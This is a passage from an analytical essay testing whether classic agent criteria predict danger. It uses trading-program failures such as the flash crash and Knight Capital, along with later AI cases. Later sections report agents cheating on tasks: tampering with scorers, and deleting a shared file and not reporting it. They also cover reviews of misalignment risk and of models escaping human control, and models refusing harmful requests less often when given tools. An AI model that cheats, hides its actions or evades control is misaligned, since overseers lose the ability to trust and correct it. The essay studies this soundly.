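In the second case, the 900 contracts sold in the first minute add 900 × 6 = 5,400 trades, so total volume is 15,400. Nine percent of that is 1,386. The program eventually sells about twice as fast as in the first case, though the number of people who want to own the contracts hasn't changed. If each contract changed hands more than about ten extra times, the program's sales would keep growing until it had nothing left to sell.

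Something like this happened in 2010. The first buyers were probably intermediaries, including high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often and hold very little. The high-frequency traders built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them in three minutes. As volume rose, the selling program sold faster, though the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders. Later, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in about 14 seconds, mostly with one another, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Buyers' standing orders fell to less than 1 percent of their morning level.

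At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The selling program continued until about 2:51.

### Whether the seller caused the crash

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, disputed the emphasis on one customer. It said that the customer's orders made up less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and that the customer sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, Waddell & Reed had also said that its trades were about 1 percent of the day's volume.

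These figures are compatible with the regulators' account, but a share of total volume is a poor measure of pressure on the price. Most of the volume came from traders who bought and sold again almost at once, while a seller who doesn't buy back needs somebody to hold what it has sold. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts more than they bought, and those adding to theirs bought about 50,000 more than they sold. The program sold about 35,000 in that time, more than the 30,000 gap between the two groups. The gap might still have existed without the program, since some of the buyers probably came in only because the price had fallen.

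*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before, including the accounts on both sides. It classes 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders and finds that the relation between their holdings and price changes was the same during the crash as before it. The 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total, or 6,000 when combined with slower market makers, so the two groups couldn't have absorbed an order for 75,000. The high-frequency traders' programs traded as usual during the crash, and sold some contracts on just before the pause.

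One alternative to the large order as an explanation for the crash is spoofing by Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. Spoofing means misleading other traders by placing orders that one intends to cancel. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) announced penalties of more than $38 million and reported that Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders on several days, including the day of the crash. But Aldrich and colleagues, who examined all the orders as well as the trades, found that imbalances as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices. They thought it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and found that the large order, placed in an already unsettled market, was enough to explain it.

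*The Flash Crash*, another paper of that name, by Menkveld and Yueshen, puts more weight on a breakdown in arbitrage. Arbitrageurs normally buy in the cheaper market and sell in the more expensive one, which connects a seller of E-minis with buyers of shares elsewhere. When they stopped, the fund company had to rely on the few buyers in its own market. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates that this cost the company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, calls the company a victim of the crash, and says nobody yet understands the true cause.

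Nobody can rerun the day without the program, and researchers haven't seen the code of the other programs that were trading. The order probably contributed a good deal, and it probably would have had much less effect on a calm day or at the pace of the company's earlier sale.

### Scoring the two programs

Both programs meet all the classic agent criteria if the criteria are read leniently. They trade without supervision, respond to incoming orders or market activity, exchange messages with an exchange's computers, and place orders that no person has individually requested.

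On the strict reading, both programs clearly have autonomy. Gensler (2010), then chairman of the CFTC, told the Senate that an investor sets up a program like the fund company's by choosing the quantity, the time period and the largest permitted share of volume from a menu and clicking "OK". The program then trades without human intervention. Neither program takes any initiative beyond carrying out an order. The case for social ability is stronger than for a thermostat, because an order is a message in a format that other programs can process, but sending orders and receiving confirmations barely counts as conversation.

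The two programs differ in feedback. The selling program set its pace by trading volume, which included its own earlier sales. It therefore meets Franklin and Graesser's requirement that an agent's actions affect what it later senses, and it meets the rest of their definition about as well as a thermostat does. But a thermostat's feedback is negative, while the selling program's was positive, because its sales raised the volume that set its pace. The definition requires feedback but doesn't distinguish between the stabilizing and runaway kinds.

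Knight's old code should have adjusted what it did next based on the trades it had made, but it received no record of them, so it arguably fails both the Franklin-Graesser definition and the reactivity criterion. One could object that it still responded to new customer orders, and perhaps to market prices when placing child orders.

| | Knight's router, working | Knight's router, old code | Fund company's selling program |
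|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin-Graesser definition, strict | Pass | Arguably fail | Pass |
| Weak notion, strict | 2 of 4, perhaps 3 | 1 of 4, perhaps 2 | 2 of 4, perhaps 3 |
| Weak notion, lenient | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| What it did | Filled customers' orders | Lost $460 million | Probably helped set off a crash |

Calling any of these systems a non-agent is debatable. Agent researchers of the 1990s considered trading a job for agents, and the agents in MIT's Kasbah system only traded. If a program that negotiates the price of a camera is an agent, it seems odd to exclude one that sells $4.1 billion of futures. The selling program is therefore not a counterexample to the necessity claim, and Knight's router is a weak one because it fails the agent criteria only on the strict reading.

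On the morning of 1 August, all eight of Knight's servers received the same kind of order and had the same access to the market. The seven harmless servers kept track of their own trades, which made them more agent-like than the eighth.

### Traders that learn to hold back

Programs that learn can harm a market in a less visible way. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several programs with some information about an asset's value learned by trial and error how much to trade. The programs came to earn more than they would have under competition, "without agreement, communication, or intent". According to Yang's (2025) slides on the paper, they used Q-learning, as did Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs.

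Informed traders in this market collude by trading less, rather than by charging more as sellers in a shop would. They hold back because each purchase moves the price and reveals part of what the buyer knows. Suppose two traders both know that a share is worth 12 cents more than its price, and that each block of shares either one buys raises the price for both by 1 cent.

| | Price rises by | Profit of the first trader | Profit of the second trader |
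|---|---|---|---|
| Each buys 4 blocks | 8 cents | 16 | 16 |
| Each buys 3 blocks | 6 cents | 18 | 18 |
| First buys 4, second buys 3 | 7 cents | 20 | 15 |

Both earn more if they buy 3 blocks each, but either could earn still more by buying a fourth while the other stays at 3. When both stay at 3, the price moves only halfway to the share's true value instead of two thirds of the way, so everyone else learns less from it. This is why Dou and colleagues say that collusion harms the market's efficiency as well as competition.

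They identify two ways in which programs come to hold back, the first of which is a price trigger. Each program buys cautiously as long as the price moves as expected. If the price moves too far, which suggests that somebody bought a fourth block, the program trades aggressively for a while. This resembles the punishments in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, but it works only if the price is a good enough clue to what the other program did. When other people's random trades move the price, a program can't tell a rival's purchase from noise.

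Trading programs can also become too cautious without any threat, because of a bias in how they learn. If a large purchase loses money because of noise, the program lowers its estimate of large purchases and seldom tries one again. If a large purchase makes money by chance, the program repeats it until the estimate falls to a realistic level. Underestimates are therefore corrected less often than overestimates. Programs that share this bias all become too cautious, and they all profit from that caution.

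*Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects to the word "collusion", which means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing. Brown counted 322 variants of it in a paper that denies any agreement or intent. The objection is partly right, because the learning bias isn't collusion by Calvano and colleagues' standard, which requires punishment. The price trigger does meet that standard, and the other investors lose money in both cases.

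These simulations show what learning traders could do, but they aren't evidence that any trading firm's programs have done it. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned, in a report on AI in the financial system, that trading programs might collude or manipulate markets without their managers intending it or even knowing. It also said a program might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make stress more likely.

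On the agent criteria, a learning trader would score about the same as Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs.

### Pre-trade limits and kill switches

The United States already had a rule against failures like Knight's. The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and it was in force when the router failed. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block three things before they reach the market:

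- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders with an obviously wrong price or size;
- orders that look like duplicates.

Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and the chief executive has to certify them every year.

Knight's unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Senior staff could see the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits or send automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. If the $6.65 billion of positions built up evenly over 45 minutes, the account passed its limit in less than a second. At that rate, even an automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. Comparing the orders that left the router with those that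 entered it would also have exposed the problem.

The previous October, one of Knight's trading desks had used data from a weekend test to quote real prices on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without checking whether others could fail in similar ways. It later paid $12 million to settle the charges over the router, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

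A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and stops it from sending new ones. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's summary of the case, includes the ability to halt a misbehaving system among the controls brokers should have. The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, which have applied since January 2018, explicitly require a kill switch that can immediately cancel all of a firm's unexecuted orders. Firms must also limit the price, value and size of each order, the number of messages they send to an exchange, and the number of times a strategy can run. When a strategy reaches that last limit, as Knight's router would have done very quickly, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

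When a person has to operate a kill switch, its effectiveness depends on how well that person understands the situation. Knight's staff were at their desks trying to fix the problem, but they made it worse. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Limits on single orders would probably not have stopped the fund company's program in 2010. CME Group described the program's orders as small, and the customer did want to sell all 75,000 contracts. A minimum price would have stopped or at least slowed the program.

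The exchange's five-second pause helped by giving buyers time to place orders. But many trading firms had also built pauses into their own programs, and these contributed to the second half of the crash. When prices fell sharply, programs that normally offered to buy and sell individual shares stopped automatically so that people could check what was happening. Each pause was sensible for the firm that used it, but together they removed so many buyers that some orders to sell at any price could be matched only with stub quotes. These were offers at absurd prices, such as one cent, that market makers posted because they had to quote something. Afterwards the exchanges and the brokers' regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

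According to MarketWatch's summary, the regulators therefore favoured halting trading in a share for everyone at once. In a trial that began within weeks of the crash, a price change of 10 percent within five minutes paused trading in that share for five minutes across all American markets. Such pauses protect against sudden price movements, but they would not affect learning traders that hold back, because those programs place smaller orders and move prices less than competing traders would.

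## What separates the harmless cases from the dangerous ones

The agent criteria are a poor guide to which of these machines are dangerous, as a simple count shows. Comparing machines with similar scores is more useful, because whatever makes one dangerous and another harmless must be something the criteria leave out.

### Thirteen systems, two definitions

In the table, FG stands for the Franklin-Graesser definition, and "weak" is how many of the weak notion's four properties a system has. A range such as 2–3 means one property is open to dispute.

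| System | FG strict | FG lenient | Weak strict | Weak lenient | Harm | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household thermostat | Pass | Pass | 2 | 4 | Usually discomfort | No |
| MCAS as first delivered | Pass | Pass | 2 | 4 | 346 deaths | Yes |
| Herbert, the can collector | Pass | Pass | 2–3 | 4 | None known | No |
| Traditional industrial arm | Fail | Pass | 1 | 4 | 34 US deaths involving stationary robots | Yes |
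| Maxims, the mail agent | Pass | Pass | 3–4 | 4 | Misfiled mail | No |
| Copilot with the EchoLeak flaw | Fail | Pass | 1–2 | 4 | No known victims, but secrets at risk | Yes |
| ShopBot | Fail | Pass | 1 | 4 | Wasted time | No |
| Kasbah trading agent | Pass | Pass | 4 | 4 | Overspent play money | No |
| Learning pricing program | Pass | Pass | 2–3 | 4 | Higher prices in simulations | Debatable |
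| X's recommender, whole system | Arguably pass | Pass | 2–3 | 4 | Small shifts in opinion | Yes, less certain |
| Language model, single answer | Fail | Fail | 1 | 3 | Possible help with weapons | Yes, less certain |
| Knight's router, old code | Arguably fail | Pass | 1–2 | 4 | $460 million lost | Yes |
| Fund company's selling program | Pass | Pass | 2–3 | 4 | Probably helped set off a crash | Yes |

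Copilot's lenient scores require the loosest reading of the criteria. Choosing which documents to fetch has to count as initiative, and Copilot has to count as affecting its later input when employees paste its answers into documents it will search again.

The pricing program's danger is debatable, so it is excluded here. Of the other twelve systems, seven are dangerous and five are harmless. The labels "agent" and "dangerous" agree when a system is a dangerous agent or a harmless non-agent. For this count, a system is an agent under the weak notion only if it has all four properties, and disputed properties don't count toward the four.

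| Reading | Dangerous agents | Harmless non-agents | Agreements out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FG strict | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| FG lenient | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Weak strict | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Weak lenient | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The lenient readings do better only because they classify nearly every machine as an agent, and most of these machines are dangerous. Classifying all twelve as agents would match agency with danger in seven cases, more than any reading in the table. On the strict reading of the weak notion, the only full agent is Kasbah's, which bargained over cameras with play money.

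The counts also depend on smaller scoring decisions. Crediting Maxims with its disputed fourth property lowers the strict count for the weak notion from four to three. Scoring X's recommender as a single ranking call instead of a whole system lowers the strict Franklin-Graesser count to three.

These numbers don't estimate how often agents are dangerous, because the machines are hand-picked. Adding twenty harmless payroll programs, each with a timer and a window with buttons, would bring the weak notion's agreement with danger to 24 of 32 cases (75 percent) on the strict reading and 6 of 32 (19 percent) on the lenient one, without making the criteria any better or worse.

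### What differs when the score stays the same

A matched pair is two systems with about the same score and very different harm. The thermostat and MCAS match most closely, with identical scores on every reading. Their most obvious difference is the power of the actuator, the part that does the physical work. A thermostat runs a heater that anyone can switch off, while MCAS moved a stabilizer that a pilot pulling with 100 pounds of force couldn't overcome. Herbert and an industrial arm with a light curtain also get about the same strict score, but Herbert could lift only 1.5 pounds. Physical power can't explain why a language model's answer might be hazardous, though, because the model moves nothing.

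Harm also depends partly on whether a system's actions can be reversed. Weld and Etzioni's softbot deletes files to free up disk space, which can destroy someone's work unless it archives them first. Reversibility explains Knight's losses less well. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake and buy back the ones it had sold, so nearly every trade was in a sense reversible, but it still lost $460 million because reversing a trade costs money and it had made four million of them. Kasbah's agents made binding offers, yet the worst result was that a visitor couldn't pay for the wine.

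The number of people a single fault can reach also seems to matter. Maxims worked in one person's mailbox, while X's recommender chooses posts for everybody who opens the feed. Household thermostats are in far more buildings than industrial arms are, but a faulty thermostat affects only its own household. Reach does not explain every case, however, since an industrial arm usually endangers only one worker at a time.

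A machine's speed matters mainly relative to how quickly people can correct it. Someone with a faulty thermostat has hours to fix it. The crew that survived MCAS needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to correct it, and Knight's staff didn't find the right fix in 45 minutes. ShopBot was harmless even though it filled in every shop's form at once, faster than anyone could supervise, because there was little to correct. Slow systems can also do damage. People in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment used X's algorithm for about seven weeks and could have left at any time, but their opinions still shifted.

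Some harm depends on what a machine is connected to. The fund company's selling program sped up partly because other programs were reselling its contracts, and German petrol stations' margins rose only where the stations had local competitors. But connections can't be the whole explanation, since Kasbah connected hundreds of agents without trouble and an industrial arm can kill someone with no other machine involved.

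The fund company's program also had an objective poorly suited to its purpose, because trading volume was a poor guide to how many people wanted to own the contracts. A ranker that adds up predicted likes and replies has a similar problem if people respond to things they wouldn't choose on reflection. MCAS, by contrast, had a sensible objective but acted on a false reading.

Finally, some systems are dangerous mainly because of what a malicious person could do with them. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so comparing them shows the effect of safeguards unusually clearly. The potential for misuse explains much of the danger from Copilot and language models, but none of the harm from MCAS, industrial arms or Knight's router, which nobody was trying to misuse.

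Seven factors are a lot for twelve machines, and someone who chooses that many after seeing the damage can explain almost any pattern. The factors also overlap, since a powerful actuator often does things that are hard to undo. Cases in which only one thing changed are better evidence, as when Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs earned much less with unfamiliar partners. A fair test of the whole list would be to score new systems on the seven factors before anyone knew what harm those systems would do.

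### A rough estimate of harm

Several of these factors fit into a simple estimate of the damage from one episode:

expected harm = error rate × actions before a stop × loss per wrong action

The actuator's power and the reversibility of its actions mostly affect how much damage each wrong action does. The machine's speed and the time people need to respond determine how many actions the machine takes before someone or something stops it.

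Suppose a mail agent acts on every prediction and is right 57 percent of the time, like the nearest-neighbour method that Payne and colleagues tested. Suppose also, using invented figures, that it files 30 messages before its user reads the daily report, and that each mistake takes a minute to fix, which costs 50 cents. At Knight, nearly every trade from the old code was an error, so the error rate was about 100 percent. The loss was $460 million over 4 million trades, or $115 a trade.

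| | Mail agent | Knight's old code | Knight's figure is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.43 | about 1 | about 2 times |
| Actions before a stop | 30 | 4 million | about 130,000 times |
| Loss per wrong action | $0.50 | $115 | 230 times |
| Expected harm | about $6 | $460 million | about 70 million times |

The harmless and dangerous cases have similar error rates. Most of the difference between them comes from the number of actions a system takes before a stop. The figures are invented, but they would have to be very wrong to change that conclusion.

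The estimate is useful for comparing remedies, but it doesn't predict Knight's loss, since the $115 is calculated from that loss. If half of the old code's trades had been correct, Knight would still have lost about $230 million. If something had stopped the router after one minute, it would have made about 89,000 trades, assuming a steady rate, and Knight would have lost about $10 million.

One weakness is that the error rate depends on when the counting starts. Over the router's whole working life it was presumably tiny, so a figure of 1 describes only the period of failure and leaves out how likely a failure was.

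Losses also don't always add up evenly. On the Lion Air flight, the captain undid most of the MCAS commands with little lasting effect, but then a few uncorrected ones killed everyone on board. An average loss per command would describe neither part of the flight. The estimate is also too simple for the fund company's program, because its earlier sales helped speed up its later ones.

The estimate's most serious omission is deliberate misuse. If a would-be attacker gets a perfect answer from a language model, the model has made no error, so the estimate puts the harm at zero. Someone exploiting Copilot's flaw would write an email designed to cause a mistake, so the error rate on ordinary questions would be nearly irrelevant. One could replace the error rate with the chance that somebody tries multiplied by the chance that they get past the safeguards, but nobody has a good figure for how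 many people try. The estimate also misses the harm from pricing programs that learn to keep prices high, because from their owners' point of view these programs are working well.

### Agents that cheat at very different rates

The criteria also fail to rank systems that all meet them. Current AI agents are language models that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often such agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. All 20 agents face the same kind of work, so they should score the same on the 1990s criteria, even if people disagree about what that score is.

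*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, nearly 80 times the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Cheating here includes tampering with the program that scores the task, reaching the goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Weld and Etzioni imagined almost exactly this failure in 1994.

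The order of the best models is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, a possible conflict of interest, but says it pays for the public tests itself.

A low cheating rate doesn't make an agent safe in other ways. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models, but they were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack behind EchoLeak.

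Gray Swan measured something close to an error rate, but the damage an agent does also depends on the loss per error, which varies with where the agent is used. An agent that cheats in 1 percent of its runs in a bank's payment system could do more damage than one that cheats in half of its runs on a student's laptop.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, offers rough evidence about losses from 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. It rates about 79 percent of the incidents as negligible or minor, meaning that they did no real damage or that people could recover what they lost. Another 17.1 percent were hard to put right, and 3.4 percent (121 incidents) were irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified these reports, a language model sorted them, and people rarely post about an agent that did its job, so they can't be used to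 estimate an error rate. Multiplying these figures by Gray Swan's percentages would also be meaningless because the tasks are different. The reports suggest that most misbehaviour by agents does little harm, and that a few incidents account for much of the damage.

### Newer measures of agency

More recent schemes replace the yes-or-no criteria with degrees. In 2023 Chan and colleagues named four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic:

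- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact: how far it affects the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it behaves as if built to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or look a long way ahead.

For example, someone using a search engine for a literature review has to type the queries, choose the papers and write the summary. A more agentic system would do all of this given only the topic.

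These characteristics don't separate the thermostat from MCAS. Both follow precise instructions, act without a human in between, pursue one measurable objective and plan nothing. The characteristics also don't account for factory robots, which lack agency under this scheme although some have killed people. The scheme wasn't meant to explain such accidents, though. Chan and colleagues treat agency as distinct from mistakes and bugs, and they wanted to anticipate harm from systems still being developed.

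Their account of delayed harm fits feeds and pricing programs better. They argue that a system's low-stakes decisions can add up to serious damage. The damage depends on how many people the decisions reach, which none of the four characteristics measures.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come closer with efficacy, one of their four dimensions of agency. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. They divide environments into simulated ones, mediated ones (where a human has to act on the output) and physical ones, and give each combination of impact and environment a level from 0 to 5. A system with a minor impact gets level 1 in a simulated environment, 2 in a mediated one and 3 in a physical one.

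The thermostat and MCAS both seem to belong at level 1 for autonomy, goal complexity and generality, because each does one simple task. Efficacy, the remaining dimension, separates them better than any of the 1990s criteria do. The thermostat has a minor impact in a physical environment, which is level 3, while MCAS could cause substantial and lasting change, which is level 4 or 5.

The scheme has trouble with two other machines. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 at level 2, so it would rank below a household thermostat. That may be right for a chatbot from 2022, but a newer model whose answers could help someone make a weapon would still reach only level 3, the same as the thermostat, if its impact were intermediate. Knight's router is also hard to place because it operated in an electronic market, which isn't a simulation, and didn't need a human to act on its output, but it moved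 no physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognize the problem in general terms when they contrast a financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions.

They call the levels a heuristic and suggest that one could add speed, scale and reversibility, three of the seven factors above. The main omissions would then be coupling, the fit between objective and purpose, and malicious use. They also point out that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and surroundings.

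*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) stayed closer to the old lists. It collected attributes of agentic AI from 21 scholarly works, and these include goal complexity and the ability to coordinate with other agents and systems. That ability closely resembles Wooldridge and Jennings's social ability, which was no sign of danger in Kasbah.

### How European law sorts systems

Two European laws mostly avoid the question of agency. The European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) lists high-risk systems by area and intended use. The list includes remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that somebody is who they claim to be, even if both use the same face-matching program. The agent criteria couldn't distinguish these two uses, but the distinction makes sense if the concern is what people do with the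 program and to whom.

When the law was still a draft, Chan and colleagues objected that sorting systems by use and setting would miss the development of agentic systems that could be risky in many sectors at once. The final Act partly answers this objection with separate rules for general-purpose models. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments of July 2026, lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems and added two new prohibitions.

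The AI Act would do little about some of the most damaging machines in the table. It covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so it would probably exclude MCAS and Knight's router, which followed rules written by engineers. Even for aircraft systems that count as AI, the Act as amended by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves most of the requirements to aviation law. That is reasonable if aviation regulators do their job, but it means the Act's list can't be read as a ranking of dangerous machines.

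The Digital Services Act sorts online services largely by how many people they reach. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10 percent of the population (European Board for Digital Services, *Report on systemic risks and mitigations*, 2026). Article 34 of the Act, *Risk assessment*, requires these companies to assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do so at least once a year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

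*Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the chapter of the law that contains the article, requires the assessment to consider recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and the company's use of data. The company can't avoid the assessment by showing that its ranker is only a program that sorts a list and stops. This settles whether X's recommender is one ranking call or a whole system, because the law applies to the service.

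A threshold based on users also misses some cases. A platform with 40 million users in the EU could run the same recommender without having to do the yearly assessment.

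## Whether agency still adds danger of its own

Someone who believes that agency is dangerous can accept every row of the table and still defend the belief in three ways. The criteria may track only one kind of danger, the loss of human control. The real agent in some cases may have been a company, or a person using the machine. Or the harmless agents may have been harmless because they were weak, and agency may become dangerous only in a capable system.

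### Loss of control, accidents and misuse

People who fear autonomous machines mostly fear losing control of them. On this view, a faulty sensor or a malicious user is a separate problem, and a machine that kills by accident is not evidence against the criteria. The seven dangerous systems can be sorted by the main way they cause harm.

| Main route to harm | Systems | Agents on the strict Franklin-Graesser reading |
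|---|---|---|
| Accident | MCAS, industrial arm, Knight's router, fund company's selling program | 2 of 4 |
| Misuse | Copilot, X's recommender, language model's single answer | 1 of 3, arguably |
| Escaping human control | None | None to count |

Because the last row is empty, the cases can't refute this defence, but they don't support it either. MCAS and Knight's router come closest to supporting it, since people struggled to stop both, but neither did anything to keep people from switching it off. Knight's case also fits the defence poorly because the server its owners lost control of was less agent-like than the seven they didn't.

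Agency is still relevant to danger, because a machine needs some of the agent properties to escape control. It has to keep running without direction, which is most of what autonomy means, and to evade people who are trying to stop it, it has to notice what they are doing, which takes reactivity. A computer virus, which Franklin and Graesser classed as an agent, can do at least some of this. Social ability seems less necessary, though it would help a machine that had to persuade someone.

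The narrower claim that a machine must have some of the agent properties to escape human control still holds, and is close to being true by definition. But having these properties is not sufficient for escape, because Kasbah's agents had all four and showed no sign of escaping control.

Accepting this defence also means accepting that the criteria are a poor guide to accidents and misuse, which account for every dangerous machine in the table. But the table mostly contains past machines, and people who worry about loss of control are mainly thinking of more capable ones, so the empty row isn't very reassuring.

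### Counting the person or the company

Another defence is that these cases define the system too narrowly. X's ranking call isn't an agent, but the company that runs it has goals, takes initiative and talks to people. A language model that answers one question isn't an agent either, but an attacker who reads the answer is. If the system includes the whole company, or the attacker as well as the model, then the dangerous systems in these cases are agents.

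If a system's owner or user counts as part of it, harmless systems meet the agent criteria too. A clerk with a payroll program meets all four of Wooldridge and Jennings's criteria, and so does an accountant with a pocket calculator. Every machine has an owner or user, so the claim that a system must be an agent to be dangerous would be trivially true, even for a bread knife.

One way to test the defence is to score the larger unit with and without each part. Adding the logs and the training to X's ranking call raises its strict score on the weak notion from zero or one to two or three. The increase is informative because the larger system, unlike the single call, can learn from people it has influenced. An attacker, however, scores four with or without the model, so the model adds nothing to the pair's agency. Anything it does add is uplift, the ability to do something the attacker couldn't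 do alone.

This defence therefore works when it covers a machine and the other machinery in its feedback loop, but fails when it also includes people. A court or regulator still has good reason to treat a company such as Meta or Boeing as the responsible party, but that doesn't help anyone decide which of Boeing's programs to worry about.

Counting people as part of the system also hides who chose the harmful step. Someone who uses a model's answer to make a weapon has decided to do so, and might have reconsidered. When an autonomous program does something harmful that nobody asked for, no person has made that decision. If agency adds a danger of its own, the lack of a human decision is a good candidate for it.

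### Weak agents and strong ones

The most promising argument that agency adds danger of its own is that it multiplies capability. The robot Herbert, the mail agent Maxims and the traders in Kasbah took initiative but could accomplish very little, so their initiative was harmless. A highly capable agent's initiative could be dangerous.

Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a system must get all 100 steps of a task right, has the same chance of success at each step, and can't correct its mistakes.

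| Chance of completing one step | Chance of completing 100 in a row |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Raising reliability from 90 to 99.9 percent per step is a modest improvement for a system that answers one question and stops, but it makes success likely for a system that must complete a whole task by itself and would otherwise have almost no chance. Real agents can retry a failed step, so they need less reliability than this. A person who asks for advice one step at a time can also finish the task, but has to notice when something has gone wrong, which the beginners in Active Site's laboratory trial often had trouble doing.

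The idea that danger is agency times capability doesn't work for every kind of harm. It implies that an industrial arm, which has hardly any agency, is nearly safe however strong it is. MCAS is also a problem for the idea, because it was dangerous despite being no more intelligent than a thermostat. A defender can reply that the power to move an airliner's tail is a capability, but then "capability" covers intelligence, physical strength and access, and the claim is little more than that powerful machines do more damage. The idea is more interesting if it is limited to intelligence as the capability and loss of control as the harm.

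Recent reviews by METR, which tests AI models, are some evidence for the limited version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means that a model pursues things its developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

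The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Anthropic's own case also begins with capability. The first of eight claims in the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly, abilities to do harm without anyone noticing.

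METR had reasoned similarly about a different risk, that models might automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence on this inadequate, but agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low because other evidence indicated that the model couldn't do such work in key fields. The margin of safety has since narrowed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

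If weakness keeps these agents safe, they will become less safe as they improve, unless safeguards and training improve too. But the reviews can't show that agency multiplies the danger. Developers already use all these models as agents, so METR had no equally capable non-agent to compare them with. Its findings fit the multiplication idea and the simpler view that capability is dangerous and agency makes no difference equally well.

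### One model, with and without tools

To separate the danger of agency from that of capability, researchers have to hold capability fixed and change only the agency. For instance, they can test the same model once as a program that answers and stops, and once as an agent that takes several steps. Several studies from 2026 come close to this, but they mainly measure whether the model goes along with a harmful request.

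The cleanest comparison comes from Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*. They tested 11 models that accept images as well as text. Each request combined a picture with a harmful question, such as a photograph of a pickpocket at work and a question about how to do the same. In one condition the model answered in a single pass. In the other it could work in a loop:

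1. Reason about the request.
2. Call a tool, which could zoom in on part of the picture, label the objects in it, read any text, or run code on the image.
3. Read the result, and either go back to step 1 or answer.

On average, the models failed to refuse 32.3 percent of the requests in a single pass and 38.0 percent with tools, a rise of 5.7 percentage points. The failure rate rose in all 11 models and on all three sets of requests. The average rise ranged from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo.

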